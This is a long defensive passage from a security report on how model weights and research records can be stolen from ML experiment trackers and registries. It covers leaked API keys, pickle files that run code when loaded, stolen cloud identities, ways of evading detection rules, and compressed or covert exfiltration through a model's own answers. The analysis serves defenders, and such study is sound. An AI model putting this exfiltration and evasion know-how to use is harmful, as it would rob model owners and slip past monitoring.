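HiddenLayer scored this flaw 6.0 and NVD scored it 7.1, both well below the forged-request flaw. According to GCVE's *CVE-2024-24595* (2024), however, CISA rated this flaw's technical impact "total" and that of forged requests only "partial". The ratings measure different things. Few attackers will be able to read the database, but one who can gets everybody's password at once.

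An intruder who controls the machine can usually read the checkpoints on its disk without any passwords. The passwords matter most after the administrator has removed the intruder, because each one still works until its user changes it. A backup of the database also contains working passwords, and teams often guard backups less carefully than the server.

HiddenLayer wrote in February 2024 that ClearML had worked with its researchers to resolve the issues well within the 90 days allowed before publication. The public record for forged requests lists a fixed version, but as of late October 2026 the record for the passwords listed none and marked every version as affected. ClearML added a login check to the file server only in version 1.16.0. An administrator of the open-source server should assume that the passwords are still readable until ClearML confirms otherwise, and should ask users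 to choose passwords they don't use elsewhere.

Upgrading to 1.14.2 stops new forged invitations but doesn't remove an account that joined a workspace earlier. Checking each workspace's member list takes a few minutes and would reveal an address like the one HiddenLayer used.

### A ZenML role over someone else's server

ZenML Cloud was a subscription service that ran ZenML servers for its customers. Each server, which ZenML called a tenant, belonged to an organization, and each user had a role that determined what they could view or change. Any user could create their own organization.

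In 2024, JFrog found that someone with view-only access to another customer's ZenML tenant could get full administrator rights over it. A request to create a role named an organization and the tenant where the role's permissions applied, but ZenML didn't check that the tenant belonged to the organization. An attacker could name their own organization, where they were allowed to create roles, together with the victim's tenant, and then assign the new role to their own account.

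MLflow's registry had a similar flaw in 2026 that let a user register a model version pointing to another person's run. In both cases the server checked whether the user controlled only one of the two objects in the request. The missing check is easy to miss in testing because both objects in a normal request belong to the same customer.

The user started with view-only access, which an organization might give to a contractor or a partner at another company to avoid sharing more. With the new role, that person could open the tenant's stored models and its secret store, where ZenML keeps the passwords and keys that pipelines need.

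JFrog noted that the secret store could contain the credentials for the team's remote artifact storage. An attacker who copied them could read the bucket directly, bypassing ZenML's permissions and logs. The credentials would keep working after ZenML fixed the role flaw, until the customer replaced them.

ZenML fixed the flaw promptly on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw received no CVE number because it was in a cloud service, so a security team that follows CVE lists would not have heard of it or thought to replace its secrets. JFrog doesn't report any misuse.

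### Where user keys sit on training machines

An attacker who finds a user's API key doesn't need a flaw in the tracker. Training jobs use these keys to save metrics and checkpoints, so the keys have to be on the machines that run the jobs.

According to W&B's *wandb login*, the W&B client looks for a key first in the environment variable `WANDB_API_KEY`, then in a settings file, then in `.netrc` in the user's home folder. If it finds none, it asks the user for one.

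Many programs share the `.netrc` file, which lists server names and the login for each in plain text. According to W&B, a key that a user passes to its login function is saved in this file. In the cluster guide from Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, a researcher logs in once on the cluster, and the client prints a message that it is adding the key to the `.netrc` file in their home folder.

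On many research clusters, every machine can read the same home folders from a shared disk, so a key saved there by one login works for all of a researcher's future jobs. An attacker who can run code as that researcher on any of these machines can also read the key.

Saved keys are a bigger risk on shared accounts, where every user can read the latest key and one person's runs may end up under another's name. In the W&B forum thread *Wandb disable local api key storage*, zqbi, who used a public computing server, complained that the client had saved their key to `.netrc` and overwritten a key that may have belonged to someone else. W&B recommended setting the key in an environment variable or passing it to the login function. The login function now writes the key to `.netrc`, so of the two, only the variable avoids the file.

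Keys in environment variables can be stolen too, as the later LiteLLM thefts show. W&B also accepts a file containing an identity token, which a separate login system can issue. The client then needs no stored API key, and these tokens usually expire automatically.

### What one key opens, and for how long

Anyone who holds a personal key has the same access as its owner. In W&B, that includes the projects the owner can open and normally the model versions colleagues have linked to the organization's registry.

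A service account is an account for a program instead of a person. Teams use one so that a nightly job doesn't stop when the employee who set it up leaves. The table compares what each key gives access to, based on the platforms' documentation as of late 2026.

| Key | What it opens | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| W&B personal key | What that person can open | The person, within limits set by the organization |
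| W&B team service account | One team's projects | A team administrator |
| W&B organization service account | Non-restricted projects of every team | An organization administrator |
| ZenML Pro workspace service account | One workspace | An older type that ZenML is phasing out |
| ZenML Pro organization service account | All workspaces in the organization | The organization's settings |
| ClearML user key | What that user can open | The user |

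A key's scope matters most when a job runs on a machine that many people share. According to W&B's *Use service accounts to automate workflows*, a service account's key can read from and write to every project in its scope. A job that only records metrics therefore has a key that could also download or replace the team's checkpoints, or those of nearly every team if the key is organization-wide.

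W&B requires each organization-wide account to have a default team, but this only determines where runs go if the job doesn't specify a team. It doesn't limit what the account's key can access.

A job run under a service account can also set another environment variable to identify the colleague it is running for, which helps a team see who started which run. But the job supplies this name, so an attacker with the key could presumably give a colleague's name, and it isn't proof of who started the run.

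ZenML Pro, the company's current paid product, is replacing keys for single workspaces with organization-level keys, which can access all of an organization's workspaces, according to ZenML's *Service Accounts*. ZenML warns that jobs still using the old keys will lose access in a future upgrade. Fewer accounts are easier to manage, but a team switching keys should check what the new account is allowed to do, since one stolen key may now reach several groups' work.

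API keys also last longer than most credentials in earlier sections. W&B's download links expire after an hour and a cloud role's credentials after some hours, but an API key normally works until someone removes it. W&B shows the full key only when the user creates it, so someone who later gets into the settings page can't copy it there, and the main risk is the copy on the training machine.

W&B's *How can I rotate or revoke access?* tells users to create a new key, switch their scripts to it and then remove the old one. This order works for routine changes because it doesn't interrupt any jobs. After a theft, however, the attacker can keep using the old key until the team has updated every script, so a team with valuable checkpoints should remove the stolen key first and accept some failed jobs.

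### The keys that the LiteLLM packages collected

LiteLLM is an open-source Python package that gives programs a single way to call many companies' language models. Attackers published harmful versions of it twice in 2026, and both sets could collect W&B keys.

The March versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, followed the exposure of an API token through Trivy, a security scanner that attackers had compromised, according to the *Incident Report* (2026) from PyPI, Python's public package index. StepSecurity, a company that protects software build systems, decoded the harmful code and found that it took, among other things, the `.netrc` file, all environment variables and the files where developers keep a project's variables. Willison (2026) also lists `.netrc`. The code therefore collected the places where the W&B client normally looks for its key.

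ClearML's `clearml.conf` isn't on StepSecurity's list, so the code may not have stolen ClearML keys stored only there. It did steal bucket keys from Amazon's standard credentials file. On Amazon machines, it also requested the role's credentials from the metadata service. Because it was running on the machine, it could request the session token that version 2 of the service requires.

Version 1.82.8 ran whenever any Python program started, even one that never used LiteLLM, and training code is mostly Python. Many researchers would not have known they had the package, because other tools install it automatically. StepSecurity names DSPy and Microsoft's GraphRAG among the projects that depend on it.

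The October version, 1.107.0, also ran every time Python started. *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) lists cloud credentials, browser passwords and tokens for AI tools among the malware's targets. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) adds environment variables, which include the W&B key on any machine that stores it in one.

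None of these accounts describes anyone using a stolen tracker key or copying a checkpoint. The attackers' first known interest was in Amazon's AI models. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that within about four and a half hours of the October upload, they were testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which models the accounts could use. The security company Wiz linked this to a known scheme in which criminals run AI services at a victim's expense. Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, though automated build machines probably made many of them, and no organization had publicly confirmed a breach by October 26. The attackers may still hold untried W&B keys, which work until their owners remove them.

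A leaked key can keep working for months, as one of LiteLLM's own did. In May, the project accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool. Staff noticed and took the file down but didn't revoke the key. In October, an attacker used it to get a token that controlled all of LiteLLM's code repositories, and then released the harmful version.

A team recovering from the October version has to clean infected machines before replacing the keys. Singh found that the package also installed a background program that repeated the theft every hour, so any new W&B key used to log in on an infected machine would soon have been stolen too.

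## Model files that run code when loaded

An attacker who can write to a model registry can sometimes get weights that the registry never held. Many model files can run code on the machine that loads them, and that code can use any storage the machine can access. The attacker replaces a model file, or adds a new version under a trusted name, and waits for someone to load it.

Suppose a team keeps a small spam classifier in MLflow, and an evaluation machine loads each new version to test it. The same machine also tests the company's main language model, which another group stores in its own bucket and has never registered in MLflow. Code hidden in the classifier could use the machine's cloud role to copy the language model, even if the MLflow server has no credential for that bucket. The attacker needs only write access to the classifier, which an open server or a stolen key could provide.

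### How a pickle file runs code

Python programs often save objects with the standard pickle module. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and Python carries them out in order when it loads the file. Some instructions create simple things such as numbers and lists, while others import a function by name and call it with arguments stored in the file.

Loading ordinary objects requires function calls. An array, for example, needs a function that sets aside memory of the right size. But Python doesn't check whether the function has anything to do with rebuilding an object, so a harmful file can name one that runs an operating system command. The call happens during loading, so a user who loads a file to inspect it has already run the code. The file can also contain a working model, in which case nothing looks wrong afterwards.

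Pickle remains common because it can save almost any Python object. The documentation for skops, a library for saving models without pickle, says this flexibility also makes pickle insecure. The manual for scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, warns that loading pickle files, or files in the related joblib format, can run arbitrary code (Debian's copy, *model_persistence.rst*). MLflow often uses a third variant, cloudpickle, which can also save functions that the user wrote in a notebook.

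### Artifacts and datasets in ClearML

ClearML's Python package loaded pickled artifacts without checking them, a flaw that HiddenLayer reported as CVE-2024-24590. To use an artifact from an earlier run, a researcher calls `get`, which downloads the file, unpickles it and returns the object. Anyone who could upload artifacts to a project could therefore run code on the computer of anyone who fetched them. HiddenLayer's test file only sent back the user, the device and the time, but a real attacker could have stolen the machine's storage bucket keys.

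ClearML even used pickle to record the location of an uploaded pickle file, although that location is a short piece of text that any plain format could hold. A plain format would have removed one unsafe load, but the artifact itself would still have been a pickle.

The other flaw in the package, CVE-2024-24591, was a path traversal in datasets. A ClearML dataset can contain links to files stored elsewhere, and anyone who could edit the dataset could choose where the package saved those files. When a colleague used the dataset, for example to merge several versions, the package could write a file anywhere the colleague had permission to write. As with the MLflow overwrite flaws, an attacker could use this to change a script that runs at the next login.

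HiddenLayer added that a link could point to a file on the colleague's own machine. ClearML might then copy a private file into a folder that outsiders can read. On a shared research cluster, that file could be a saved key or a cached checkpoint.

Both flaws were in the Python package, so a team has to upgrade every installation of it. W&B similarly tightened its own client in 2026. According to the release notes in *pypi wandb 0.29.0*, the client now rejects file and artifact names that contain relative paths when downloading artifacts.

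### Nine CVEs for one cause in MLflow

MLflow has a separate loading function for each kind of model. HiddenLayer's *MLflow Vulnerability Report* (2024) shows that several of them unpickle a file that another user may have uploaded. Each of the nine CVEs has a severity score of 8.8.

| CVE | What the victim loads or runs | First affected version |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-37052 and CVE-2024-37053 | scikit-learn model | 1.1.0 |
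| CVE-2024-37054 | PyFunc model, MLflow's general wrapper for Python models | 0.9.0 |
| CVE-2024-37055 | pmdarima model, for forecasting | 1.24.0 |
| CVE-2024-37056 | LightGBM model, based on decision trees | 1.23.0 |
| CVE-2024-37057 | TensorFlow model with custom parts | 2.0.0rc0 |
| CVE-2024-37058 | LangChain agent, an application built on a language model | 2.5.0 |
| CVE-2024-37059 | PyTorch model | 0.5.0 |
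| CVE-2024-37060 | Recipe, a ready-made MLflow workflow | 1.27.0 |

HiddenLayer's report also covers CVE-2024-37061, which concerns MLflow Projects. A project is a package of code with a settings file that contains the command to run. Running another person's project executes that command, much like running any downloaded script.

HiddenLayer wrote to MLflow on December 20, 2023, and followed up four times before MLflow acknowledged the report on February 27, 2024. HiddenLayer published the flaws in June without listing a fixed version for any of them. GitLab lists the affected versions as the first affected version "or newer", with no upper limit. A security scanner that uses such records will keep reporting the flaws after every upgrade, and a team may learn to ignore the warnings.

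These CVEs are hard to fix because the behavior comes from pickle itself. JFrog calls this kind of flaw an inherent vulnerability. HiddenLayer's list arguably counts one design choice nine times, but it is still useful because it shows data scientists that loading a colleague's PyTorch model carries the same risk as loading a scikit-learn one.

MLflow now offers pickle-free formats for several kinds of model and plans to make them the default in an upcoming release. Most users should notice no difference, but PyTorch users will have to supply an example input. In August 2026, MLflow still listed cloudpickle as the default for scikit-learn models that it logs automatically.

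Changing the default save format doesn't stop an attacker, who can still save a harmful model as a pickle file. According to HiddenLayer's report, whoever logs a scikit-learn model can set its format, and that setting determines how MLflow loads the model on the victim's machine. Protection requires the user's machine to refuse pickle files when loading, whatever format the model's record specifies. A team with years of pickled models in its registry would have to convert them first.

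### Archives that unpack outside their folder

An archive packs many files into one and stores a path for each. A program that unpacks it should keep every file inside the target folder. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-15031* (2026), MLflow's PyFunc code unpacked archives without checking the stored paths, so a doctored archive could overwrite files elsewhere on the machine. As with the other file-writing flaws, the attacker might then be able to run code there.

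The March 2026 record described the flaw as affecting the latest version. OSV's *CVE-2025-15031* (2026) gives it a severity score of 8.1, while INCIBE's *CVE-2025-15031* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists 9.1. GitLab lists a second flaw of the same type, affecting versions before 3.7.0, in code that unpacks archives for Databricks' remote-computing feature. The danger is greatest on clusters that several teams share, because one team's archive could overwrite another team's files.

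### One poisoned model on Google Vertex AI

Vertex AI, Google's managed platform for training and serving models, has its own model registry. Palo Alto Networks' *ModeLeak* describes how the security company's research team, Unit 42, deployed one poisoned model in a test project and used it to copy the other models deployed there.

The researchers exported a harmless model that they had trained on the platform and found that its files specified the container image that would run it. They replaced this image with one of their own, which opened a remote connection back to them, then imported the altered model into the registry and deployed it. The attack relied on Google's platform running the software specified in the model's files, and didn't involve pickle.

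Google ran the deployed model in a separate cloud project that it manages on the customer's behalf, under a service identity called `custom-online-prediction`. This identity had read-only permissions, and the researchers' attempts to create, change and delete things in the clusters that ran the models all failed. But they could list the deployments, and the list included the names of the other models' container images. They used the identity's token to download these images to a machine outside the platform.

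The same identity could also read the storage buckets that held the deployed models. The researchers copied every model the project had deployed, including the adapters of its fine-tuned language models. An adapter is a small set of weights that fine-tuning adds to a base model. Google's web console had disabled the export button for a fine-tuned language model, but the adapter was in a bucket the poisoned model could read.

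An adapter works only with its base model. If Google keeps the base model private, a thief can't run the fine-tuned version on other hardware, although the adapter may still reveal something about the training data. The conventional machine-learning models were complete, so a thief could use them straight away.

The researchers deployed the poisoned model themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how often a real team would deploy one. In their scenario, a data scientist downloads the model from a public repository and deploys it without knowing what it does. They took models only from their own project and don't report reaching another customer's models.

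In a separate test, the researchers needed only permission to create a custom training job. Their job ran under another Google-managed service identity, which could read the project's database tables and read and write all its storage buckets. Palo Alto Networks reports that Google fixed both problems, but doesn't say whether Google narrowed the permissions, separated the models or did something else.

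### Safetensors and what it leaves out

Many developers respond to these attacks by storing weights in formats other than pickle. One such format, safetensors from Hugging Face, consists of a short header with each array's name, type and shape, followed by the numbers. A program that loads the file copies the numbers into memory and calls no function named in the file. To run code through a safetensors file, an attacker would have to find a bug in the program that reads it, which an attack through pickle doesn't require.

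In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) compared how five popular frameworks save models and how five model-sharing sites distribute them. They then examined the source code of Keras, a neural network library, and Skops, because these too promise to load complete models safely. Both describe the model in JSON, a plain text format. The researchers found six previously unknown flaws, each of which let a model file run an attacker's code on loading.

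Three of the vulnerabilities were in Keras. A model file could name an ordinary Python function as if it were a layer of the network, and Keras would import and call it (CVE-2025-1550). Keras 3.9 limited imports mostly to its own modules, so the researchers used one of Keras's own functions to switch off its safe mode during loading (CVE-2025-9906). Keras also ignored the safe-mode setting without warning when loading files in an older format (CVE-2025-9905). Version 3.11.3 fixed this.

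Skops asks users to approve unfamiliar types before it loads a file. In two of its flaws, CVE-2025-54413 and CVE-2025-54412, Skops checked one name and then used another, the same kind of mismatch that undermined MLflow's path checks. Version 0.12.0 fixed both. The remaining flaw, CVE-2025-54886, was in a feature that writes a description page for a model. If the model file wasn't in Skops' format, the feature loaded it with joblib, which relies on pickle. Version 0.13.0 requires the user's permission first. Since MLflow's pickle-free option for scikit-learn uses Skops, a team that switches to that option should install Skops 0.13.0 or later.

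The study didn't test safetensors, so the six flaws it found aren't evidence against that format. Their cause supports using it. Keras and Skops have to rebuild a whole model, so their files can name functions to call, which a safetensors file can't do. When the researchers reported one of the Keras flaws, Google's security team told them that "models are code", a description that fits any format that rebuilds a complete model.

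A safetensors file doesn't contain the code that builds the network. For common designs, that code is in a library the user already has, but new designs often come with their own. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found custom code in 36,697 of about 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. The study identified many of these by file name, so some may not need the code to load. Nearly two thirds of the models with custom code generate text. If the user turns on `trust_remote_code`, the custom code runs with all of the user's permissions, whatever format the weights are in.

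Other files in a registry entry can also be harmful. According to GitLab, in at least version 3.8.0, when MLflow deployed a model without a separate environment, it copied entries from the model's list of required packages straight into a command. An attacker could therefore put commands in that list without changing the weights. In versions up to 3.10.1, a doctored description file could run a script in the browser of a colleague who viewed it on MLflow's web page.

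Safe labels can also make people less careful. Digregorio and colleagues ran a small survey of 53 people who had loaded or shared models. On a scale of 1 to 10, respondents' average comfort with loading a shared Keras model rose from 4.5 with safe mode off to 7.8 with it on. The researchers also uploaded their attack files to Hugging Face with its permission, and the site labelled two of the Skops files "Safe" because none of its scanners supported the format.

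### Checksums, signatures and a weak hash

A tracker can record a model file's checksum and compare it with that of the file it later downloads. According to ZenML's *Server & SDK*, ZenML added this check for cloudpickle artifacts in version 0.96.3, released in August 2026. It stores a checksum when it writes the artifact and checks the file against it before loading, because any malicious code would run during unpickling.

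Comparing a model file's hash with the recorded one would catch an attacker who replaced the file in the bucket but couldn't change the recorded hash. On ClearML's older file server, users had to make that comparison themselves. The check doesn't help against someone who can register a new model version, because the tracker records a correct hash for the harmful file. If that person can also move an alias such as "champion", deployment code that uses the alias will load the harmful version.

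Someone can also alter a file after the check. Before version 3.11.0, MLflow put some downloaded models in temporary folders that other users of the same machine could change, according to GitLab. On a cluster with shared storage, another user could have altered a model between the download and the load.

The W&B client checks artifacts with MD5, a hash function for which an attacker can build two different files with the same hash. Snyk's *wandb@0.29.0* explains that the client could therefore accept a substituted file as the original when it downloads or verifies an artifact. This weakness became public in July 2026 as CVE-2026-15605.

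The attacker has to build both files, because there is no practical way to match the MD5 hash of a file that somebody else made. This method therefore doesn't work on a colleague's existing checkpoint. The attacker would have to contribute a harmless model, wait for the team to approve it, and then find a way to replace it with a harmful file that has the same hash.

Red Hat's *CVE-2026-15605* (2026) gives the flaw a score of 3.1, and NixOS's *CVE-2026-15605* lists 2.3 under a newer version of the scoring system. Low scores make sense because the flaw is hard to exploit. But both are based on a small loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity, which is odd for a flaw that makes a client accept the wrong file.

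Snyk reported in late August 2026 that W&B's source code contained a fix that no release yet included. Version 0.29.0 keeps MD5 as the default hash and offers XXH128 as an alternative, according to its release notes (*pypi wandb 0.29.0*). XXH128 is fast and good at catching accidental damage, but it isn't designed to stop someone from deliberately building files with matching hashes. The September notes, *pypi wandb 0.30.0*, mention no change to the hash. MLflow has a similar weakness in the fingerprints it calculates for datasets, and GitLab describes that weakness, too, as difficult to exploit.

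A digital signature protects against an attacker who can change both the files and their recorded hashes. The signer calculates a strong hash of the model's files and signs it with a private key. The loading machine checks the signature with the matching public key. An attacker with full control of the tracker and the bucket can't produce a valid signature without the private key.

Signing works only if the loading machine refuses files that have no valid signature from an approved signer. If each training job signs its own checkpoints, the training machine needs access to the key, and an attacker who controls that machine can sign a harmful model. A person who signs after review can keep the key elsewhere, but has to review a pickle file by examining its instructions without loading it. A pickle file with a valid signature can still run code, because the signature only proves who approved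 the file.

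## How far a foothold reaches toward stored weights

A foothold is the first access an attacker gains. The flaws and thefts described so far provide four main footholds: reading files on the tracking server, stealing the server's service identity, stealing a user's key, and replacing a model file that someone later loads. How close each one brings the attacker to the weights depends mostly on which accounts can open the artifact store.

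### Three ways to set up a tracker

In an all-in-one setup, a team runs MLflow on its own cloud machine with proxied access, and the server's role can read and write the bucket that holds every checkpoint. Some smaller teams keep the checkpoints on the server's own disk instead.

A team can use W&B's cloud service but keep its artifacts in its own bucket. W&B signs temporary links to the files, so the training machines need only a W&B key.

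A records-only tracker receives metrics, settings and the address of each checkpoint, but not the checkpoint files. Training jobs write the weights to a bucket in a separate cloud account, under a role that the tracking server can't use.

The table shows how far each foothold reaches. It assumes that the server has a role instead of a saved bucket key, and that some of the team's models are in a format that can run code, such as pickle.

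| Foothold | All-in-one server | Hosted tracker with the customer's bucket | Records-only tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| File read on the server | All checkpoints if they are on its disk; usually none if they are in a bucket | Run records and possibly user keys | Run records and checkpoint addresses |
| Stolen service identity | Every checkpoint | Every checkpoint, and possibly other customers' | No weights |
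| Stolen user key | Every checkpoint that user can read, which by default is all of them | Every checkpoint that user can open | No weights |
| Replaced model file | Every checkpoint the loading machine or its user can open | Every checkpoint the loading machine or its user can open | Every checkpoint the loading machine can open |

**File read.** An attacker who can read the disk of an all-in-one server with local storage can find and copy every checkpoint on it. If the checkpoints are in a bucket, most file-read flaws expose MLflow's settings but not the checkpoints. CVE-2023-1177 was an exception because the server would also fetch remote files for the attacker.

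Customers of a hosted tracker can't patch or inspect the server. JFrog's attack on a self-hosted W&B server exposed other users' API keys, but it required the database files to be on the same machine as the server, which is less likely in a large cloud service.

The worst case for an all-in-one server is theft of its service identity, which attackers attempted in August 2026. The stolen credentials expire after some hours, but that is long enough to copy most models directly from the bucket.

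To steal the equivalent identity from a hosted tracker, an attacker would have to break into W&B itself, which is presumably much harder than breaking into one team's server. But W&B's shared cloud service has one identity for all customers, so an attacker who controlled it might be able to open the bucket of any customer whose organization ID they knew.

With a records-only tracker, the server's role gives access to the run records but to nothing in the weights account. If someone later lets the server read the weights bucket, for instance so that its web page can show files, the team is back to an all-in-one server.

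**Stolen user key.** On an all-in-one server, the attacker can read whatever the user can, and the result is much the same on a hosted tracker. W&B's download links expire after an hour, but that barely slows a thief who can use the key to request new ones. If the customer allows the links to work only from its own network, a thief can't use the key to download the files from an outside computer.

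A key to an experiment tracker that stores only records gives no access to weights. But if the key came from a researcher's laptop that also holds a login for the account where the weights are stored, an attacker who controls the laptop has both credentials.

When an attacker replaces a model file with one that contains their code, the code runs on the machine that loads the model, with that machine's permissions. Keeping the weights away from the tracker doesn't protect them if the loading machine can reach them.

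A records-only tracker stores no model files, but an attacker who can edit its records may be able to change the address listed for a model. Suppose an evaluation machine looks up the "champion" model's address in the tracker, downloads the file there and unpickles it. If the attacker has changed the address to point to a malicious file, the machine runs the attacker's code under the role that reads the weights bucket. The setup that stops the other three footholds doesn't stop this one, unless the machine accepts only approved locations or file formats that can't run code.

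How far the code gets also depends on what runs beside the model. JFrog tested two platforms that serve models to users, KServe and Seldon Core, by uploading a malicious model to each. KServe isolated the model well enough that the code couldn't reach other models or datasets. Seldon Core kept all its models in one container, so the code could copy or alter the others. A flaw in the Linux kernel can still let code escape from a KServe container.

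An attacker can also use one foothold to gain another. In an attack that JFrog outlines, a data scientist loads a malicious model from a public website, and the attacker uses the registry login saved on that person's computer to add harmful code to every model in the registry. Each colleague who loads one of those models then gives the attacker another machine and another set of credentials. An attacker who starts with the foothold in the table's last row can therefore gain the one in the stolen keys row within one working day, if enough people load models.

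### Five platforms entered with valid credentials

IBM's X-Force Red, a team that companies hire to attack their own systems, has described model theft from registries in practice. *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes* (Hawkins and Thompson, January 2025) covered Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning, Google's Vertex AI and BigML, a smaller commercial platform. Later that year, Hawkins's *Becoming the trainer* covered MLflow and Amazon's SageMaker.

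| Platform | Access the attack started from | What the attackers took | Where the theft shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Machine Learning | A data scientist's login token | Any model available to that account | Storage logs and the workspace's record of model lookups |
| BigML | An API key left in public code | Private datasets | Rules in IBM's accompanying white paper |
| Vertex AI | Access tokens on an engineer's computer | Any model the engineer could open | Google's Data Access audit logs |
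| SageMaker | Amazon keys left in a public code account | All files of a registered model | Amazon's activity log |
| MLflow | A username and password in a notebook | All files of a registered model | The server's web log, with extra logging turned on |

None of these thefts needed a software flaw. On Azure, the attackers used device-code phishing, in which the victim types a code into Microsoft's real login page and so logs in the attacker's device. For Vertex AI, they began with an email that ran malware, gained more privileges in the company's Windows network, and moved to the computer of an engineer who used Google's command-line tools.

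The MLflow theft took more steps, most of them outside MLflow. The attackers took over a data scientist's workstation, found the scientist's Azure login there, and opened a notebook that sent its results to MLflow and contained the MLflow password in plain text. They then used MLflow's ordinary functions to list the registered models and download one.

An attacker can also start from the training code. In another of Hawkins's scenarios, the attackers found a code-repository token on a shared drive and changed a project file that the training system fetched automatically. This gave them control of a SageMaker machine. Hawkins notes that environment variables on such machines often include the login for a tracking server.

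In the SageMaker theft, the stolen keys needed only read access to SageMaker and S3. Many companies give this kind of access to auditors, dashboards and monitoring tools because it can't change anything, but it is enough to copy a model's weights. The attackers needed write access only when they went on to replace the model.

Each download was a normal request from a valid account, so defenders could detect the theft only from the pattern of requests. Hawkins's rule for SageMaker flags an identity that lists the models, looks one up and downloads files, all from the same network address within 24 hours. A careful attacker could avoid the rule by spreading those steps over a week. Amazon's log also leaves out downloads of individual files by default, so many teams would have a record of someone listing the models but not of the downloads.

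For MLflow, Hawkins tells administrators to start the server with extra logging options, then search the log for requests that list model versions or fetch files. One suggested search is for the name of IBM's attack tool, which will find only attackers who use that tool and don't hide its name. The other searches will also match every researcher who downloads a model, so administrators have to know what normal use looks like. On Vertex AI, IBM's tool exported the model to a storage location and then copied it from there, which leaves an extra trace and an extra copy.

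Hawkins writes that X-Force Red carried out the scenarios in the 2025 follow-up during client engagements, so they worked against real companies. The article doesn't give the number of clients or how often their defenders noticed the attacks. The attacks also took little knowledge of machine learning. The speaker's introduction in the slides for IBM's conference talk *Becoming the Trainer* (2025) lists data scientist, machine-learning engineer and cloud engineer under "I am not".

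### What the records give away without the weights

Three of the footholds reach only the run records in a records-only tracker, but those records still help a thief. Hawkins points out that registries hold information about the best-performing models, which an attacker can use to choose one to steal or replace.

Suppose a team has saved 50 checkpoints of a 70-billion-parameter model, each 140 GB. Without the metrics, an attacker who later gets into the bucket has to guess which one to take or copy all 7 TB. At one gigabit per second, copying everything takes about 15.5 hours, while copying only the best checkpoint takes 19 minutes. The smaller transfer is much easier to hide among a research group's normal downloads.

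An attacker can also use the records to choose whom to phish next. MLflow normally stores the username that started each run and, when it can find it, the version of the code. The attacker can see who trains the best models, and that person's computer or account can probably open the weights.

The settings of the runs are valuable even without the weights. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report on how companies could protect the techniques behind their models, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A competitor who learned those techniques early could save a lot of computing power.

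Such knowledge is hard to guard because it is small. The RAND team notes that it can leak through channels far too slow for weights, including a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A tracker collects much of it in one place, including the failed runs, from which a competitor can learn what not to try. If each run's text record takes 50 KB, the records of 1,000 runs total 50 MB and take 40 seconds to copy over a connection limited to 10 megabits per second.

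Moving weights out of the tracker does not protect the research recorded there. That may be acceptable for a company that fine-tunes a public model, since its settings are rarely secret. For a company that develops new training methods, the run records could be worth nearly as much as the latest checkpoint.

### How long the copying takes

The size of a model's weights in bytes is the number of parameters times the bytes used for each. At two bytes each, 70 billion parameters take 140 GB and a trillion take 2 TB. The transfer time in seconds is eight times the size in bytes, divided by the connection's speed in bits per second.

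| Model | One gigabit per second | The same, compressed 16-fold | Ten megabits per second | The same, compressed 16-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters (140 GB) | 19 minutes | 70 seconds | 31 hours | 2 hours |
| One trillion parameters (2 TB) | 4.4 hours | 17 minutes | 18.5 days | 28 hours |

These times are for a connection that no one else is using. A checkpoint that includes the optimizer state can be two to three times as large, so the 140 GB model would take up to 56 minutes at the faster speed. A thief who only wants to run the model can skip the optimizer state if it is in a separate file.

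The 16-fold figure comes from *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026). Engineers normally compress a model only about fourfold, so that it still runs efficiently. A thief can compress it further because the stolen copy doesn't have to run until after some repair. The researchers grouped similar pieces of the weights, stored one representative for each group, and did the same with the remaining errors. To restore the model, they rebuilt approximate weights and trained them briefly on ordinary text.

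The test used Qwen2-1.5B, a small public model with 1.5 billion parameters. At 1.15 bits per parameter, its accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by only 1.6%. The repair used a billion tokens (pieces of text), about 0.01% of the amount its developers trained it on. Going from 16 bits to 1.15 makes the weights about 14 times smaller rather than 16, which makes little difference here.

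It is less certain that this carries over to the largest models. The team also compressed a 7-billion-parameter version to about 1.5 bits per parameter and repaired it with only 50 million tokens. It scored 48.5 on the same exam, compared with 34 for a standard compression method and around 70 for the original model, so a thief would have had a clearly worse copy. The paper's suggestion that a 70-billion-parameter model might shrink 160-fold is based on how closely the rebuilt weights match the originals, and the team didn't report how well a model restored from that size performs. Sixteen-fold compression is a reasonable planning figure for a defender, and 100-fold is a possibility to watch.

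Compression changes little for a thief on a fast connection, because 19 minutes is already short, but it matters when the defender limits outgoing traffic. Brown and colleagues modeled such a case. An attacker controls a server that answers users' questions, and the defender inspects everything that leaves, so the attacker has to hide pieces of the weights in ordinary answers sent to fake accounts. The number of days needed is the compressed size of the weights divided by the amount the attacker can hide per day.

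Assuming a fixed chance of detection each day, a shorter theft is less likely to be detected. If that chance is 1% and the theft takes 100 days, the attacker finishes unnoticed about 37% of the time. With 16-fold compression, the theft takes a little over six days and the attacker finishes unnoticed about 94% of the time.

Limits on outbound traffic don't suit trackers well. A company can tightly cap traffic from a server that answers questions, because it sends out small amounts of text. But trackers are partly meant to send large files to researchers, and a limit low enough to stop a thief would stop the researchers too. If an attacker steals the service identity of an all-in-one server, the files go straight from the bucket to the attacker, so a limit on the server's own connection doesn't affect them.

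Such a limit works much better with a records-only tracker, because the tracker's normal traffic is small. The weights account can then have a separate, strict limit if people never need to take whole checkpoints out of it. Researchers have proposed stronger versions for the servers that answer users. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a scheme meant to make covert theft take days to years instead of minutes to hours. The scheme checks the model's answers, so it wouldn't detect a download from a registry.

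### How far this applies to frontier laboratories

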